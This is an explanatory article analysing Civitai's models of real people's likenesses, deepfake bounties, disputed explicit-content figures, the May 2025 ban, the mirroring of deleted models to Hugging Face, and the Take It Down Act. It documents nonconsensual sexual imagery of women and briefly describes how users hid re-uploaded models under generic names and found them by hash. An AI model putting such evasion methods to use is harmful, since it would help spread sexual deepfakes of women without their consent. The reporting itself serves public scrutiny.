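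Neither team could tell what people did with the files. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy", but only 0.2 percent "nude" and 0.1 percent "nsfw". Because a rule prohibited sexual portrayals, these tags reflect what uploaders were willing to admit. A few were more open in their descriptions. One creator of a model of an adult performer explained that they had trained it on explicit pictures, so its output would tend to be explicit too.

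The counts are weakest for women who aren't public figures, like the private person in 404 Media's investigation. Hawkins and colleagues found that some people tagged "Celebrity" were not celebrities, and at least one subject had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 individuals by asking three language models who each likeness model was meant to depict and keeping the answers that matched, a method that works only for people with a public record.

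### Maier's 20 percent

Maier's company said in December 2023 that less than 20 percent of posted content was PG-13 or above. Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 40.6 million images posted to the site. For December 2023, they found that 56 percent were rated above PG, which is the same threshold.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. By "content", Civitai might have meant models, articles or comments as well as images. It might also have re-rated old pictures before January 2025, when the researchers assembled their data. But in a 2024 study, the same researchers and a colleague reported 56 percent for October 2023 and 73 percent for April 2024. The later data give almost exactly the same figures for those months, so any large re-rating would have had to happen before the earlier study. Automated classifiers tend to rate pictures of women as more explicit than they are, which could inflate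 the researchers' number, but the ratings were Civitai's own, so the company would have had the same problem. Unless Civitai was counting something quite different, its figure was wrong.

Maier had a better case against the claim that 60 percent of the site's content was not safe for work, a figure he said dated from June 2023. Wagner and Cetinic put the share at 51 percent that month. But Maier had implied that things had improved since then, and by their measure the share was higher in December.

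The 56 percent figure comes from Wagner and Cetinic's monthly totals, which combine the most explicit material with content Civitai rates PG-13, including revealing clothing, violence and light gore. It therefore doesn't measure pornography alone. Ghosh and colleagues counted only content rated R or higher, so their 43 percent for bounties is a stricter measure and isn't directly comparable.

It leaves out images that people made but did not post, as does Civitai's own figure. In December 2023, users posted about 21,000 images a day, while Civitai reported that they were generating 3 million a day. Even if every posted image had come from the site's own generator, those images would make up less than 1 percent of its output.

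The trend after the investigation is clearer. Between November 2023 and December 2024, the number of PG images posted each month grew almost fivefold, while the number rated PG-13 or above grew almost fourteenfold and reached 80 percent of the total. Adult requests also grew as a share of bounties, passing half of the weekly total by September 2024. The hobbyists Maier had described were still active and posting more than before, but adult material was growing much faster.

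None of this establishes Jason Koebler's claim that the "vast majority of uses" were nonconsensual porn. Neither study measured how many of the adult images showed real people, and most may show invented people or cartoon characters.

### Whether the safeguards worked

By the time Ghosh and colleagues collected their data, some bounty pages carried a notice about real people. The notice allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, and it gave the person concerned or a legal representative a way to request removal. Civitai doesn't document how it chose which pages got the notice. The researchers found the notice on 85.6 percent of the safe deepfake bounties and 58.3 percent of the adult ones.

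The second percentage covers only 24 adult bounties, of which 14 had the notice and 10 did not. The 14 are more awkward for Civitai, although the missing notices have attracted most of the criticism. Each of the 14 had a notice saying that the request involved a real person and that only work-safe images were allowed, yet each also had an example picture that Civitai itself had rated R or higher. The company said in 2023 that a human moderator would review this combination before it became visible. Either that review did not extend to bounties, or moderators let these through. Some of the pictures may have shown a pose or an outfit rather than the target, which would make approval easier to understand.

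The study can't say how many other deepfake bounties Civitai caught and removed.

In three of the bounties, posters claimed to be requesting their own likeness. In a fourth, the poster said the woman was his wife, but only after other users questioned the ethics of his post. Civitai had left the question of consent to whichever users saw the request. The bounty resembles one that 404 Media reported in 2023, and the study's dates allow it to be the same one, but Ghosh and colleagues do not identify it. They point out that nobody could verify the poster's claim and that the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

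The rule covered the pictures on display and not the model, a gap that better enforcement would not have closed. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that a likeness model did not strictly break the rule as long as its example images were not explicit.

Civitai was stricter about minors. It banned all photorealistic depictions of them, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce such images. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for sexual images of children. Those models are illegal or close to it almost everywhere, which makes banning them an easier decision, but the comparison suggests that banning a whole category worked better than restricting how each model's page could look.

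### The ban of May 2025

Civitai adopted such a ban for real people in May 2025. 404 Media reported that it covered all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, and that the company attributed it partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe. Civitai was also under financial pressure. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, the company lost its credit card processor that month, and from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card.

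These causes are hard to separate, but the payment companies had the most immediate power over Civitai's business. Civitai had kept likeness models up through almost two years of published evidence from academics and reporters, and it changed the rule when it was having trouble accepting payments.

Wagner and Cetinic told 404 Media they had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models in the purge. That is roughly the total one would expect from the 34,000 or so at the start of the year, new celebrity models arriving at the December rate of 2,400 a month, and some that nobody had tagged. The purge also undercuts the argument that such models are too hard to find, since tens of thousands were already marked in Civitai's own data.

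Civitai gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before their models disappeared, and users used that time to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025) describes an archiving effort on Discord with hundreds of members, who shared software for copying Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress's name on Hugging Face would find nothing. On a separate website, users could find the copies by entering a model's old name, its old address or its hash, a long code computed from the file's contents that is the same for identical files.

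Maiberg found more than 5,000 of the deleted models this way, using a spreadsheet that Wagner and Cetinic had given him. Hugging Face could have done the same. A host with a list of hashes can detect exact copies whatever their names, but it will miss files that a user has altered even slightly.

Researchers and journalists have read Hugging Face's rules differently on whether the copies broke them. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a clause against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", and thought that all likeness models probably violated it. Maiberg later found nothing in the content policy that explicitly forbade such models. The company may have changed the wording in between. It did not answer Maiberg's questions. Its head of communications later told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that the team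 was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited the publication to report any it knew of.

The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The archivists were still uploading, and Maiberg could find only what their website listed, so more may have survived elsewhere. Even so, the ban made likeness models harder to find. Someone looking for a model of a minor influencer could previously search Civitai, one of the most popular AI sites in the world, but now had to know about an obscure website.

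Ghosh and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that both safe and adult deepfakes still appeared to be present on Civitai despite the ban. Their systematic data end four months before the ban, so they did not measure how much remained. The site also remained important for adult material in general. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of adult AI video to a few open models, including the Wan 2 series, and names Civitai among the few sites that distribute most variants of these models.

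### Images, models and the law

The Take It Down Act became US law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Act covers intimate images. A likeness model trained on clothed photographs contains none, so the law does not appear to reach the model or a bounty requesting one. The Act would cover a realistic nude that someone made with the model and published. Civitai's old policy drew a similar line and had the same weakness, because a woman can demand the removal of a picture she has found but not of the model that made it. Civitai's ban of May 2025 therefore went further than the Act required.

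Newer tools may also be making the ban less important. Hugging Face hosts small web applications called Spaces, some of which alter photographs that users upload. Someone who wants to undress a particular woman with one of these doesn't need a LoRA of her, or a bounty to get one made. AI Forensics monitored such applications for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) and found that 73 percent of the requests were sexual and that 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. Women were the targets in 95 percent of cases. Two days after the report was published, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised the findings in a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Of the nearly 500 Spaces that the researchers had reviewed, only 3 percent showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked users' prompts or pictures.
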